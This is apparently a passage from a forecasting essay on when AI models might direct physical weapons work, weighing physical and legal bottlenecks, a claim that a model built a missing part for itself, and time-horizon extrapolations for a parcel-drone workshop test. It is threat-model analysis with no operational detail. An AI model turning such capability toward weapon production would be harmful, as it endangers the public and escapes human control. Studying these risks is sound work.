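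Those who expect physical constraints to persist, as Anthropic does for now, can accept even the earliest of these dates. Even with a perfect plan, a model has to wait for deliveries and chemical reactions, and legal restrictions on materials still apply. Faster AI research doesn't shorten those waits or make suppliers more willing to break the law.

The reply is that better planning can reduce the physical work needed. A planner that catches faults early wastes fewer batches, and one that can instruct unskilled workers reduces the need for scarce specialists. *Self-Building Labs* showed that a model can make a simple missing part for itself. This reply is fairly convincing for conventional weapons, where the inputs can be bought and mistakes are easy to recover from, but weak for nuclear weapons.

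Suppose that directing the work in the parcel-drone test would take an engineer 100 hours. If models' horizons for directing a workshop matched their horizons on METR's software tasks, a model should succeed in four attempts out of five by about the end of 2027. If they matched the much shorter horizons that Naam found for real work at OpenAI, a model would reach that success rate in about the middle of 2029, assuming the same rate of improvement. Repeated trials in 2028 would therefore give good evidence about which starting point was more accurate.
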